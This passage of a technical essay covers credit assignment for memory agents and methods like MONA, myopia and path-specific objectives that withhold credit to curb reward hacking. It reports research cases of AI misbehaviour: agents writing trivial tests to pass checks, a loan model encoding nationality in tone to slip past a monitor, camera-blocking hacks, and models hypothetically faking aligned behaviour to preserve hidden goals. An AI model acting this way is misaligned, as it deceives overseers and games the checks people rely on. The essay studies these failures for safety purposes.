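
A later reward can also change an agent's behavior without changing any weights. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, keep the model frozen and write the rewards into the store. Their agent operates websites and plays text adventures. After each attempt, a language model rates how much every action contributed to the result. The program then adds up the ratings from each step to the end of the attempt, with a discount $\gamma$ for delay:

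$$G_t = \sum_{u=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,u-t}\,r_u.$$

It stores this *return* together with a short description of the situation and the action taken.

When the agent meets a similar situation, the program retrieves the closest entries. It takes the average return of all of them, $\hat V$, and the average return of those with a particular action, $\hat Q$. It then shifts the model's score $z$ for that action:

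$$z' = z + \beta\,(\hat Q - \hat V).$$

Actions that did better than average in the past become more likely. Li and colleagues prove that this shift exactly solves a standard reinforcement learning problem, which is to maximize the expected advantage minus a penalty for departing from the original model.

In one task, the agent had to find customer reviews in a shop's administration pages. The frozen model scored "Catalog" at 0.90 and "Marketing", the correct section, at 0.70. Past returns changed the scores to 0.40 and 1.40. If these were the only two options, the probability of choosing "Catalog" would fall from 55% to 27%.

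On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the agent attempted every task five times in a row. On the fifth attempt, it succeeded on 51.4% of tasks, compared with 36.3% for the same model without memory and 43.0% for a version that received transcripts of its past attempts. The experiments cost about $290, whereas WebRL, a method that trains the model's weights, cost about $9,900 with a different model.

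Most of the benefit came from having the stored returns, rather than from how they were used. On the administration site, the average success rate over the five attempts was 39.5% without memory, 48.4% with the retrieved returns added to the prompt, and 52.3% with the shifted scores.

These returns give credit to past actions on websites but not to the act of writing. The program saves every step under a fixed rule, in a format the designers chose. If the description of a page omits the one detail that determines which button works, good and bad returns for the same button are stored under the same description and average out. The agent never learns to record the missing detail.

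## Withholding credit across memory on purpose

Most of the methods so far try to carry credit from a later result back to an earlier write, but some safety researchers want to block that credit. An agent that gets full credit for its writes learns to write whatever raises its later score, including things that make the later task easier without improving the work. A coding agent that writes its own tests can write tests that almost any program would pass. A recommender system can shift its users' tastes until their clicks are easy to predict. If a write gets no credit for its later effects, training puts less pressure on the agent to steer its own future inputs.

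### Myopia as a stop-gradient

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger calls an agent *myopic* if it considers only how best to answer the question in front of it. A comment under Abram Demski's essay *IID vs Myopia* quotes Hubinger's suggestion for building such an agent, "a stop gradient preventing any optimization outside of that domain." The designer chooses this boundary deliberately, whereas truncated backpropagation cuts credit in a similar way by accident.

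Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, explains why training within such a boundary should discourage manipulation. Suppose a network answers a series of questions, and its answer to the first can make the second easier. The manipulative answer adds 1 to the loss on the first question and takes 5 off the loss on the second, so the total falls by 4. But training computes the gradient for each question separately, so the first question's gradient pushes against the manipulative answer. The second question's gradient strengthens whatever computation gave the easy answer, which need not be the one that made the question easy. Demski compares these other computations to parasites, because they share the gain without incurring the extra loss on the first question. The manipulative pattern is still penalized for that loss and eventually loses out to patterns that answer the first question honestly.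 In the first section, the memory cell with the stop-gradient behaved this way, and its write shrank to zero while the total loss doubled.

Demski allows for an exception when the same computation manipulates the first question and exploits the second, because the gain then reaches the computation that did the manipulating. Demski considers this fragile, since competing patterns would take the gain away. The overlap may be more common in networks with memory. Recurrent networks use the same weights for every write, which is why writes trained on short delays often work for long ones. A manipulative write that is rewarded within the boundary could likewise carry over to delays beyond it.

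Demski calls the argument a rough intuition and asks whether anyone can formalize it. The argument also doesn't rule out an *inner optimizer*, a part of the network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. If one formed, all the gradients would go to a single coherent structure, and few other patterns could exploit its strategy.

In *IID vs Myopia*, Demski writes the boundary as a table of weights for how much decision $n$ should count reward $i$. In the strictest form of myopia, the weight is 1 when $i = n$ and 0 otherwise. In the episodic form, it is 1 for all rewards in the same episode. Even under the strictest form, a predictor can still gain by choosing a prediction that makes itself come true, because the reward for it arrives in the same step. Hubinger responded that the objective should depend only on the output, not on the output's consequences.

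### Replacing later credit with a judgment

A fully myopic agent has no reason to learn steps that pay off only later, and most useful work contains such steps. Google DeepMind's *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA) substitutes an overseer's judgment for the missing credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its return, which includes all later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead train the action at step $i$ on

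$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the reward the step earns at once and $r^A_i$ is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing how the task turns out.

In the policy-gradient version, the agent runs the whole task as usual, so later steps still read what earlier steps wrote. The program then splits each rollout into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and applies an ordinary policy gradient, so each action gets credit only for the reward and approval at its own step.

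In the memory cell, the overseer might look at the write and judge that the store should hold about 5. The approval is then $-(m-5)^2/2$, and together with the write cost it trains the store to hold 3.3. The total loss is 6.3, compared with 6 under full credit and 18 with no credit. Suppose a bug in the later charge gives a reward of 50 whenever the store holds 10 or more. A controller with full credit that explores enough will find the bug, because the reward exceeds the write cost of 25. The controller trained on approval stays at 3.3, whether or not anyone knows about the bug.

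Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward that an optimal agent would expect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the future reward that the expert would expect. They also use a causal diagram to compare the agent's incentives under MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this is true of every later state and reward, while in MONA it is true only of the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. An agent trained with MONA can therefore still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good.

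### One step's output as the next step's input

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers don't want. Two of their environments use Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and have two steps each. Both training methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward also trained the first step.

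In the first environment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program with the tests in view. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's score is mostly the fraction of those tests it passes. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, every test used a list that was already sorted, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent on the tests they had written but lower on a separate set of good tests.

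The MONA agent got no reward for broad tests either. Its tests probably stayed broad because the model already wrote reasonable tests before training and nothing pushed it to narrow them. The environment was also somewhat artificial. Gemini had already learned to solve such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer.

The second environment is closer to the memory agents of the previous section. The model reads a loan application, writes a summary, and then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns $1$ and a wrong one earns $-1$, so the best average reward without nationality is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Another language model checks the summaries and penalizes any reference to nationality.

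Farquhar and colleagues ran each method five times. The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 with almost no penalties, because it had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. When they changed only the nationality on an application, from Welsh to English, the agent described the same income and expenses in more doubtful terms. Its reward fell sharply on applications with changed nationalities. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect it.

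The penalty didn't cause the encoding. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

They also gave the summaries to a frozen copy of the original model. Early in ordinary training, the tone influenced the frozen reader too. Later, the trained reader extracted more information from the summaries than the frozen one did, so the writer and reader had adapted to each other. Designers of memory agents usually want this kind of adaptation. MemPO, for instance, rewards a summary for making the correct answer more likely, and in this environment that score would reward the hidden nationality directly.

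### Camera Dropbox and the optimization horizon

In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, the agent moves on a four-by-four grid and should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice. The blocked camera preserves the effect of an early action until a later action can use it to earn extra reward.

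Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and adds new experiments with a learned overseer:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best short run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

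The ideal approval comes from an agent that already behaves as intended. To build the learned approval, Heath trained one simple classifier to predict intended behavior and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Its hacking rate was zero, but this is weak evidence of safety because the agent failed at almost everything and so had little chance to hack. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs. They show that MONA's performance depends heavily on the overseer, but they don't show what longer training with a learned overseer would do.

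Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether MONA can remove the hack from an agent that already uses it, not just keep agents from discovering it. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training stopped this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behavior from scratch.

A designer can also extend the horizon over which the agent earns credit from one step to a few. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons led to more hacking, but when the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. When blocking the camera took more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. A designer who doesn't know what the hack looks like can't calculate the safe horizon in advance.

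Shorter horizons are not always safer. An agent can take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good on its own, then find the rest within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues expect such accidents to be much rarer than hacks found by optimization, but they can't prove that MONA rules them out.

### Credit that returns through the overseer

The method fails if the overseer bases approval on what actually happens later. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. No credit flowed back from the agent's own second step, but the agent still learned to encode nationality, this time in a form the frozen model would respond to.

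Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways to construct approval by how much each depends on outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer asks how they would finish the task themselves and whether the step would help. This restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. They usually prefer that the overseer judge whether the step looks useful, assuming the agent will continue. A prediction market is riskier, because traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why. At the other end, the overseer plays out the whole task and adds up the real rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

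Much of the progress with memory agents described in the previous section came from moving toward this unsafe end. The deletion tests of Jia and colleagues measure how a memory entry affected a later answer, which makes them good at finding useful writes, but they would be just as good at finding a write that helped by exploiting a flaw in the quiz.

### The cost in performance

MONA gives up reward by design, since it doesn't train the agent on the total. In the loan task, the reward above 0.4 came from using nationality, so losing it was the aim. The loss matters more when the overseer can't recognize a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers didn't measure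 this loss on a task where unforeseeable plans are possible and good. In 2025, they recommended against training the systems of the time with MONA and proposed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer check.

### An outer loop that restores the incentive

Cutting credit in one training procedure doesn't help if an outer procedure still selects for later effects. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *hidden* if pursuing it would raise an agent's performance but training doesn't lead the agent to pursue it. They built small tests to see which training methods reveal such an incentive.

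In one test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The environment stores that move as a single bit that the agent can't see, and the reward at each step depends on the bit and the new move:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The test's designers want the agent to be myopic, so it passes if it defects.

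When Krueger and colleagues trained agents with REINFORCE and counted only the current reward, the agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added *population-based training* as an outer loop, which trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The inner loop still counted only the current reward, and the outer loop compared agents by their reward at a single step. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate.

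The outer loop ranks agents by reward to decide whose parameters to copy, and that reward already includes the effect of each agent's previous move. Suppose everyone cooperates and earns 0. An agent that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once, and the outer loop may copy it. From the next step on, its own defection is in the store and it earns −0.5, less than the cooperators, which makes it a candidate for replacement. No derivative or reward passes from one step to the next within the agent's own training, but selection still favors agents whose earlier writes to the store lead to higher reward later.

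To check that this wasn't specific to population-based training, Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with a second REINFORCE learner that maximized the total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared again, but only with intervals longer than one step. A supervised test gave similar results to the game. The model had to predict two random numbers that average zero, and a bad prediction of the second made the first easier to predict next time. Ordinary gradient descent learned the best prediction of the second number, but population-based training often pushed the model toward the bad one.

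Even without an outer loop, an agent that gets no credit for future rewards can still learn to act in ways that increase them. Krueger and colleagues tested this with *Q-learning*, which estimates the reward for each action from past experience. They gave the agent no credit for future rewards and had it take a random action 10% of the time. If both previous moves were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly sees the rewards for defecting after a defection, −0.5, and for cooperating after cooperation, 0. Cooperation can then look as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time, and longer runs suggested that this would last. This happened only from a contrived start, with one artificial memory of a bad defection and a first state of cooperation; otherwise,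 the agent always learned to defect. The effect also depends on hiding the agent's previous move from it, because an agent that could see that move would keep a separate estimate for each case.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves agents among copies of the environment so that each inherits the store another left. The benefit of cooperating then goes to a competitor. Swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop and stopped the failures in Q-learning. But in small populations with an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

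Context swapping made no clear difference in a simulated recommender system, where showing users an article raises their interest in its topic and satisfied users return more often. Population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but it also shifted users' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in systems with an accuracy above 60%, so weaker learners may have been unable to exploit the incentive. Context swapping may have failed because the copies of the environment diverged and required different behavior.

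The experiments are tiny, but outer loops are common. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) points out that engineers who adjust training settings and keep what works are also running a weak outer loop. If a company trained ten agents with MONA and deployed the one with the highest total reward, it would select for the multi-step effects that MONA did not credit. Choosing one agent in ten is weak selection, and the essay leaves open whether such choices have a significant effect.

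### Cutting a causal path

MONA withholds credit for everything that happens after a step. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) withhold it only for effects that travel through one part of the world, which they call *delicate state*. It is hard to specify a good reward for delicate state, such as a user's political beliefs, and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm.

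Let $a$ be the agent's action and $Z_a$ the delicate state that would follow from it. Ordinary training maximizes the total reward $U(a, Z_a)$. A *path-specific objective* replaces the delicate state with the one that would follow from some default action $\bar a$:

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

The action still gets credit for its other effects, including long-term ones, but not for changing $Z$, because the value of $Z$ in the formula doesn't depend on $a$. If the functions are smooth and the default equals the current action, the derivative with respect to $a$ is the same as with a stop-gradient on $Z$. Treating the memory cell's store as delicate, with an empty store as the default, would again leave only the write cost to train the controller.

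An ice-cream example shows the difference between reading delicate state and steering it. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching an ice-cream cone by a long path and 10 for reaching it by a short one. A person is blocking the short path, but the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compute the reward as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The agent still responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

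They also returned to the recommender simulation, treating users' interests as the delicate state. Population-based training now scored each system under simulated interests that its own recommendations hadn't changed, such as interests held at their starting values. This applied the cut to the outer loop, which had caused the problem. Over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly with almost no loss of accuracy. Users' loyalty, which the designers were happy to let the system influence, changed as much as before. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more drift by the end.

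Users' interests still drifted under the path-specific objective, and they drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random, because users in this simulation always grow more interested in what they see. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if harm is unlikely as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call this property *stability* and say it is hard to prove.

The method also needs a way to compute what the delicate state would have been. Over more than one step, designers can't determine this from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or extra assumptions. For an agent with a notes file, they would have to decide what the file would contain by default. If the whole file counted as delicate, the agent would get no credit for useful notes either.

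### Goals that reach past the boundary

The main objection to all of these methods is that credit assignment determines which behavior training strengthens, but not what the trained model is trying to achieve. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic cognition. A model could do well on every step in training because it has learned a goal that extends far beyond each step.

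*Non-myopia stories* collects arguments for why an AI trained on short-term rewards might still pursue long-term goals. Its example is an AI that earns a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day. "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until midnight", and both earn the same reward, so training may well produce the simpler one. A language model might also learn to plan ahead by imitating people.

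Another argument, which the essay attributes to Richard Ngo, applies directly to MONA. If overseers reward steps for their expected future value, a model can score well by predicting the long-term consequences of each step itself and choosing the steps with the best predicted outcomes. Training then strengthens long-term planning, even though no credit passes between steps.

Training could even favor long-term goals over short-term ones. Suppose the stamp collector has learned to value only blue stamps. If it cares only about today, it passes up other stamps and loses reward. If it cares about blue stamps in the long run, it may collect every color during training to keep training from changing its goal, then pursue blue stamps later. The second version earns more reward each day, so a myopic training process would favor it.

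Models might also cooperate across the boundary by reasoning about copies of themselves. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from the agent in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. But an agent that expects its predecessor to reason as it does may conclude that if it doesn't press the button, its predecessor probably didn't either. It would then give up 1 point and avoid losing 10.

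In a blog post also named *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that an agent might choose a step that commits its future selves to its own goals, which may differ from its reward. But they say reinforcement learning gives it no incentive to do so, and they don't think it will necessarily happen. They also think training methods can shape how an AI relates to its future selves more finely than is possible for people.

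That reply is strongest when the long-term plan lowers the agent's reward during training. An agent that refuses to press the button loses a point each time, and each loss trains it to press, regardless of why it refused. *Non-myopia stories* makes the same point about cooperation between copies, except for models no longer in training and cooperation that raises the current reward. The blue-stamp argument falls under the second exception, because the model with the long-term goal never gives up any reward.

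Approval also limits which plans training can reward. If a plan works for reasons the overseer doesn't see, those reasons add nothing to the approval. This answers part of Ngo's argument, since MONA strengthens only the foresight the overseer shares. But MONA doesn't determine how a model uses its ability to predict consequences after learning it.

The experiments don't settle the disagreement. MONA removed the camera hack from a small network that had learned it from reward, which shows that the method can reverse a habit when the approval penalizes it. The experiment didn't test a model that has a long-term goal but looks good at every step. On the other side, a commenter on *Non-myopia stories* observed that nobody seemed to have shown long-term behavior emerging from myopic training without an outer loop. Another commenter cited Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning runs, but those agents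 cooperated because of a biased estimate, not because they had a long-term goal.

One contributor to the discussion of *Open Problems with Myopia* doubts that rewarding behavior can ever reliably produce myopia, and thinks training will have to act on the model's internal workings. Hubinger's preferred objective, which depends only on the output, would probably need such a method, because a model that ignores consequences can behave exactly like one that plans ahead.

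The hardest case for a memory agent is a write that carries no immediate penalty, because training without later credit then provides no signal to change it. If a language model saves a line that will influence its future behavior, and the overseer sees nothing special in that line, MONA neither strengthens nor removes the habit. After training, the model can keep writing and reading such notes for as long as the store lasts.

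## Whether the agent ends where credit assignment stops

Under one possible definition of where an agent ends, a store belongs to the agent if and only if training credits writes to that store for later results. The two memory cells from the first section have the same store, but it would be part of the agent in the cell where the gradient of the later loss reaches the write, and part of the environment in the cell where a stop-gradient blocks that gradient.

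The definition is a reconstruction from several related ideas, none of whose authors states it outright.

### Ideas that come close

In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith draws a similar boundary in time. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training directly pressures a model to optimize. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this period can't be longer than six months, because no gradient responds to consequences after training ends. It may be much shorter. An *intuitive episode* is any natural-looking unit that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

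In a transformer, later predictions read the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the gradients of those predictions also train how the model writes these keys and values. Training can therefore pressure a language model to think beyond the next word, even if we call each word prediction an episode.

Carlsmith uses the incentivized episode to decide which goals reach beyond a model's training horizon, not what the model consists of. A remark appended to Carlsmith's text extends the idea from time to space. It describes an episode as roughly the region of time and space spanned by everything on a path from an agent's action to a reward. A notes file whose contents later earn reward lies inside that region.

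Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, writes that people usually model learning by assuming a single subject that takes actions, has memories and serves as "the locus of rewards and punishments", although the subject is really a collection of cells. *Self-Improvising Memory* gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for a reward. Cells in the paw touch the lever and cells in the gut receive the food, so no single cell has both experiences, and the association belongs to the rat. The unit that learned is the one in which a reward to some parts changes what other parts do.

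An advantage of drawing the agent's boundary where credit assignment stops is that the boundary's position affects the agent. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that the position of the usual boundary can matter very little. For example, a program that learns a video game often receives a shrunken copy of the screen, and an engineer can count the shrinking as part of the agent or the environment. Many algorithms behave identically either way, as long as the set of functions they can learn stays the same.

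Redescribing the problem changes only the theory. In Jiang's example, a learner faces two equally common situations, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0, but it can only predict 0.5 for both. The learner gets an average reward of 0.5 however the theorist describes the situations. A standard analysis guarantees that 0.5 if they are described as one situation with a random reward, but only −0.5 if they are described as two.

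Moving a stop-gradient, on the other hand, changes the parameters that training produces. In the memory cell, $w$ either settles at 2 or falls to 0. An engineer can find where credit assignment stops by reading the training code, regardless of what anyone calls the agent.

### Control and function

Reinforcement learning has a textbook rule for where the agent ends. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto place anything the agent can't change arbitrarily outside it. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not its knowledge, since someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Under this rule, a robot's motors and sensors and a person's muscles are all outside the agent. The computation of reward is also outside, even if it happens inside the body.

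This rule doesn't settle whether a memory belongs to the agent. It excludes what the agent can't control, but doesn't necessarily include everything the agent can control. Its result can also depend on small details of the design. Peshkin and colleagues describe two ways to give a learner $L$ bits of memory. The designer can add $L$ actions that each change one bit, so rewriting the whole memory may take several steps. Or the designer can combine every ordinary action with every possible memory content, which multiplies the number of actions by $2^L$ but lets the learner change the same bits arbitrarily in a single step. With eight bits, the first design adds 8 actions and the second multiplies their number by 256.

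A different test is based on what a store does for its user. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers compare two people going to a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. Their general principle is that a process we would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count as thinking when it happens outside.

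They list four features that make Otto's case clear:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. The other three concern reading, so a store could pass most of this test without learned writing, whereas the credit definition concerns only writing.

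The two tests also differ on whether history matters. Clark and Chalmers give the most weight to the information's present role. They imagine a twin of Otto who is identical from the skin inward but whose notebook says 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the notebook affects what he does now. By contrast, the two memory cells on their first run have the same contents and behave identically. Only their training differs, so a functional test has to treat them alike.

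When Clark and Chalmers write that the world deserves "epistemic credit", they mean recognition for its part in thinking, not a training signal.

Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, accepts the functional test, on which function matters more than location, but denies that Otto's notebook functions like Inga's memory. Biological memory reconstructs what it retrieves and regulates its own reliability, and a notebook does neither. On this stricter view, a plain text file would also fail the test, while an agent that revises its notes as new information arrives would come somewhat closer to passing.

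### The same behavior without credit

Most language-model agents in use have frozen weights, so no later result changes how they write to memory. If the definition depends on current training, these agents have no memory of their own. A notes file would be part of the agent on the last day of training and part of the environment on the day of release, even though the agent used it the same way on both days. The same problem arises for a model that takes gradient steps in deployment, because its later successes and failures don't change how it writes to memory.

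We could instead ask whether training assigned credit to the writes in the past. But then two carts that behave identically can get different verdicts. Suppose one cart learned from reward when to set its memory bit, while a programmer wrote the same rule into the other. The bit has the same function in both carts, but it would count as part of the agent only in the first.

On the past-tense version, it is also unclear which store training credited. *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines credit assignment as "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements". Training improves a way of writing, which is stored in the weights, and the deployed agent applies it to files that didn't exist during training. In two cases, the agent benefited from different writes than the ones training credited. The memory writer that Tencent trained inside three memory systems also worked well in a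 fourth. The Memorizing Transformer learned to write from uses within 512 tokens and then relied on entries that were many thousands of tokens old.

The clearest counterexample is the streaming agent of Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood, which by design writes to memory through fixed random projections. In its maze task, it did much better than a network that learned its writes. The memory is in the same program as the rest of the agent, and the agent can't do the task without it, so it seems wrong to call the memory part of the environment just because its projections are untrained. A memory can therefore belong to an agent even if its writes receive no credit.

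### Credit that runs through the world

Receiving credit isn't sufficient to make something part of the agent either. In the Camera Dropbox environment, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the push that blocks the camera for the extra reward that follows. By the credit definition, the box is therefore part of the agent under ordinary reinforcement learning but part of the environment under MONA, which withholds that credit.

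The same goes for almost anything an agent moves, builds or breaks on the way to a reward. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes money as a kind of distributed credit-assignment algorithm. Businesses learn from payments what their customers value, but this doesn't make a bakery and its customers one agent.

One could reasonably say that a box isn't a store because the agent doesn't use it to keep information, but this relies on the functional test to decide which credited things count as memory. Counting only credit that arrives as a gradient through the store would exclude the box, but also the cart's memory bit and every text memory that an agent learned to write from reward. It would also make a robot's floor part of the robot if engineers trained the robot in a simulator that passes gradients through the physics.

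In Memory-R2, Yan and colleagues treat the memory store as outside the agent, even though training assigns credit for writes to it. They say that memory turns the agent's past actions into part of its "future environment". In their formal description, the model extracts facts and picks an operation, and a fixed rule then produces the next state of the store, just as an environment is described in reinforcement learning.

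This description supports their objection to comparing rollouts whose stores have diverged, but the objection also holds if we call the store part of the agent. The two rollouts would then enter the next session with different internal states, and comparing them would be just as unfair.

Their system also shows that components can relate to the same memory store in different ways. The fact extractor is trained on rewards that depend on the store but never reads it. The manager reads from the store and writes to it. The model that answers the questions also reads the store, but it stays fixed during training. If the agent consists of the extractor and the manager, the main reader of its memory is outside the agent.

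### Two agents and a light switch

Credit can also pass between systems that we would normally call separate agents. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents that share a reward and can send each other short messages. They compared two methods:

- In *reinforced inter-agent learning* (RIAL), each agent learns which message to send by Q-learning, as it learns its other actions. No gradient passes between agents.
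- In *differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL), agents send real numbers during training. The gradient of the receiver's error flows back through the message and into the sender.

After training, agents of both kinds can send only discrete messages. To prepare DIAL agents for this, Foerster and colleagues added noise to the channel, which pushed their messages toward two well-separated values.

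One of their tasks is a riddle about prisoners. Each day, a warden brings a randomly chosen prisoner into a room with a light switch. The prisoner can set the switch and can announce that everyone has visited the room. The team gains 1 point if the announcement is correct and loses 1 point if it is wrong. The switch is a one-bit store like the cart's, except that the prisoner who reads it may not be the one who set it.

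With three prisoners, DIAL and RIAL both learned an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, whether or not the agents shared weights. DIAL with shared weights was the fastest. With four prisoners, it again did best, and RIAL without shared weights did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

The gap was larger in a game with handwritten digits. Each of two agents sees a digit and has to name the other's digit after receiving four one-bit messages. DIAL agents learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL agents failed to learn the task.

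A smaller example shows why. Suppose two agents each see a random bit, and the first can send a one-bit message to the second. The second then acts, and the reward is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on both bits and the action. Until the agents agree on a code, every message leads to $+1$ and $-1$ equally often. The sender's average prediction error is zero whatever it sends, so Q-learning doesn't teach it to prefer any message. In DIAL, the gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the contributions from good and bad outcomes don't cancel.

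If only gradients count as credit, a DIAL pair is one agent and a RIAL pair is two. But RIAL also credits messages for later results, because the whole team receives the reward. Both pairs are therefore single agents under the definition as stated, and DIAL differs only in providing more informative credit.

There is a case for treating the DIAL pair as a unit. One agent's error trained the other's messages, and neither agent alone has the code they developed, just as no single cell in the rat has the association the rat learned. We have to look at both agents to explain why a message means what it does.

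In use, though, the two run separately. Each has its own observations and its own internal state, and all that passes between them is a few bits. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves that we can always treat partners as part of one agent's environment while their policies stay fixed. Let $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ be the probability that the shared world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ and its partners take actions $b$, and let $\rho(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the partners choose $b$. The environment that the agent faces is then

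$$\tilde T(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \rho(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

which averages over what the partners might do. Whatever policy the agent follows, its experience has the same distribution and its expected return stays the same. When the partners learn, this environment changes from one episode to the next.

This result covers how a DIAL agent acts but not how it trains. The sender's update uses a derivative from inside the receiver, which an environment that returned only observations and rewards wouldn't supply. So the DIAL pair is one system for training and two for acting, and nothing about gradients requires us to treat either count as the true one.

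### Paths that nobody meant to store

Martin and colleagues study how an agent's surroundings can serve as memory without any dedicated store. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she later sees the folded corner, she knows she saw the page unfolded before.

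They prove that an artifact makes part of the past redundant. If $H$ is a history that contains an artifact and $O_{t+1}$ is the next observation, there is a shorter history $H'$, with one observation fewer, such that

$$\mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H) = \mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H'),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The agent can drop an observation without losing any information about what comes next.

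Under one definition, an agent *externalizes memory* if agents of the same design, with the same capacity or less, do worse in a copy of the environment without artifacts. The accompanying experiments tested whether a smaller agent with artifacts could match a larger one without them. An agent had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid and was rewarded only when it arrived. It saw noisy images of the nine cells around it, and in some versions the shortest path to the goal was visible on the ground.

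An agent with a capacity of 16 weights per action and a visible path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path, so the path replaced up to 48 weights. Without a path, these linear agents needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal. Randomly wandering paths and geometric landmarks also helped some agents. For instance, an agent with 256 weights per action and a random path did better than one with 400 and no path.

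These results show that the surroundings can replace internal capacity, but it's less clear that the results show memory. The designers drew the path, so it doesn't record anything the agent did, and a signpost could pass the same test. Martin and colleagues take the result to suggest that reading may be more fundamental than writing. One could also conclude that the test measures any kind of useful information.

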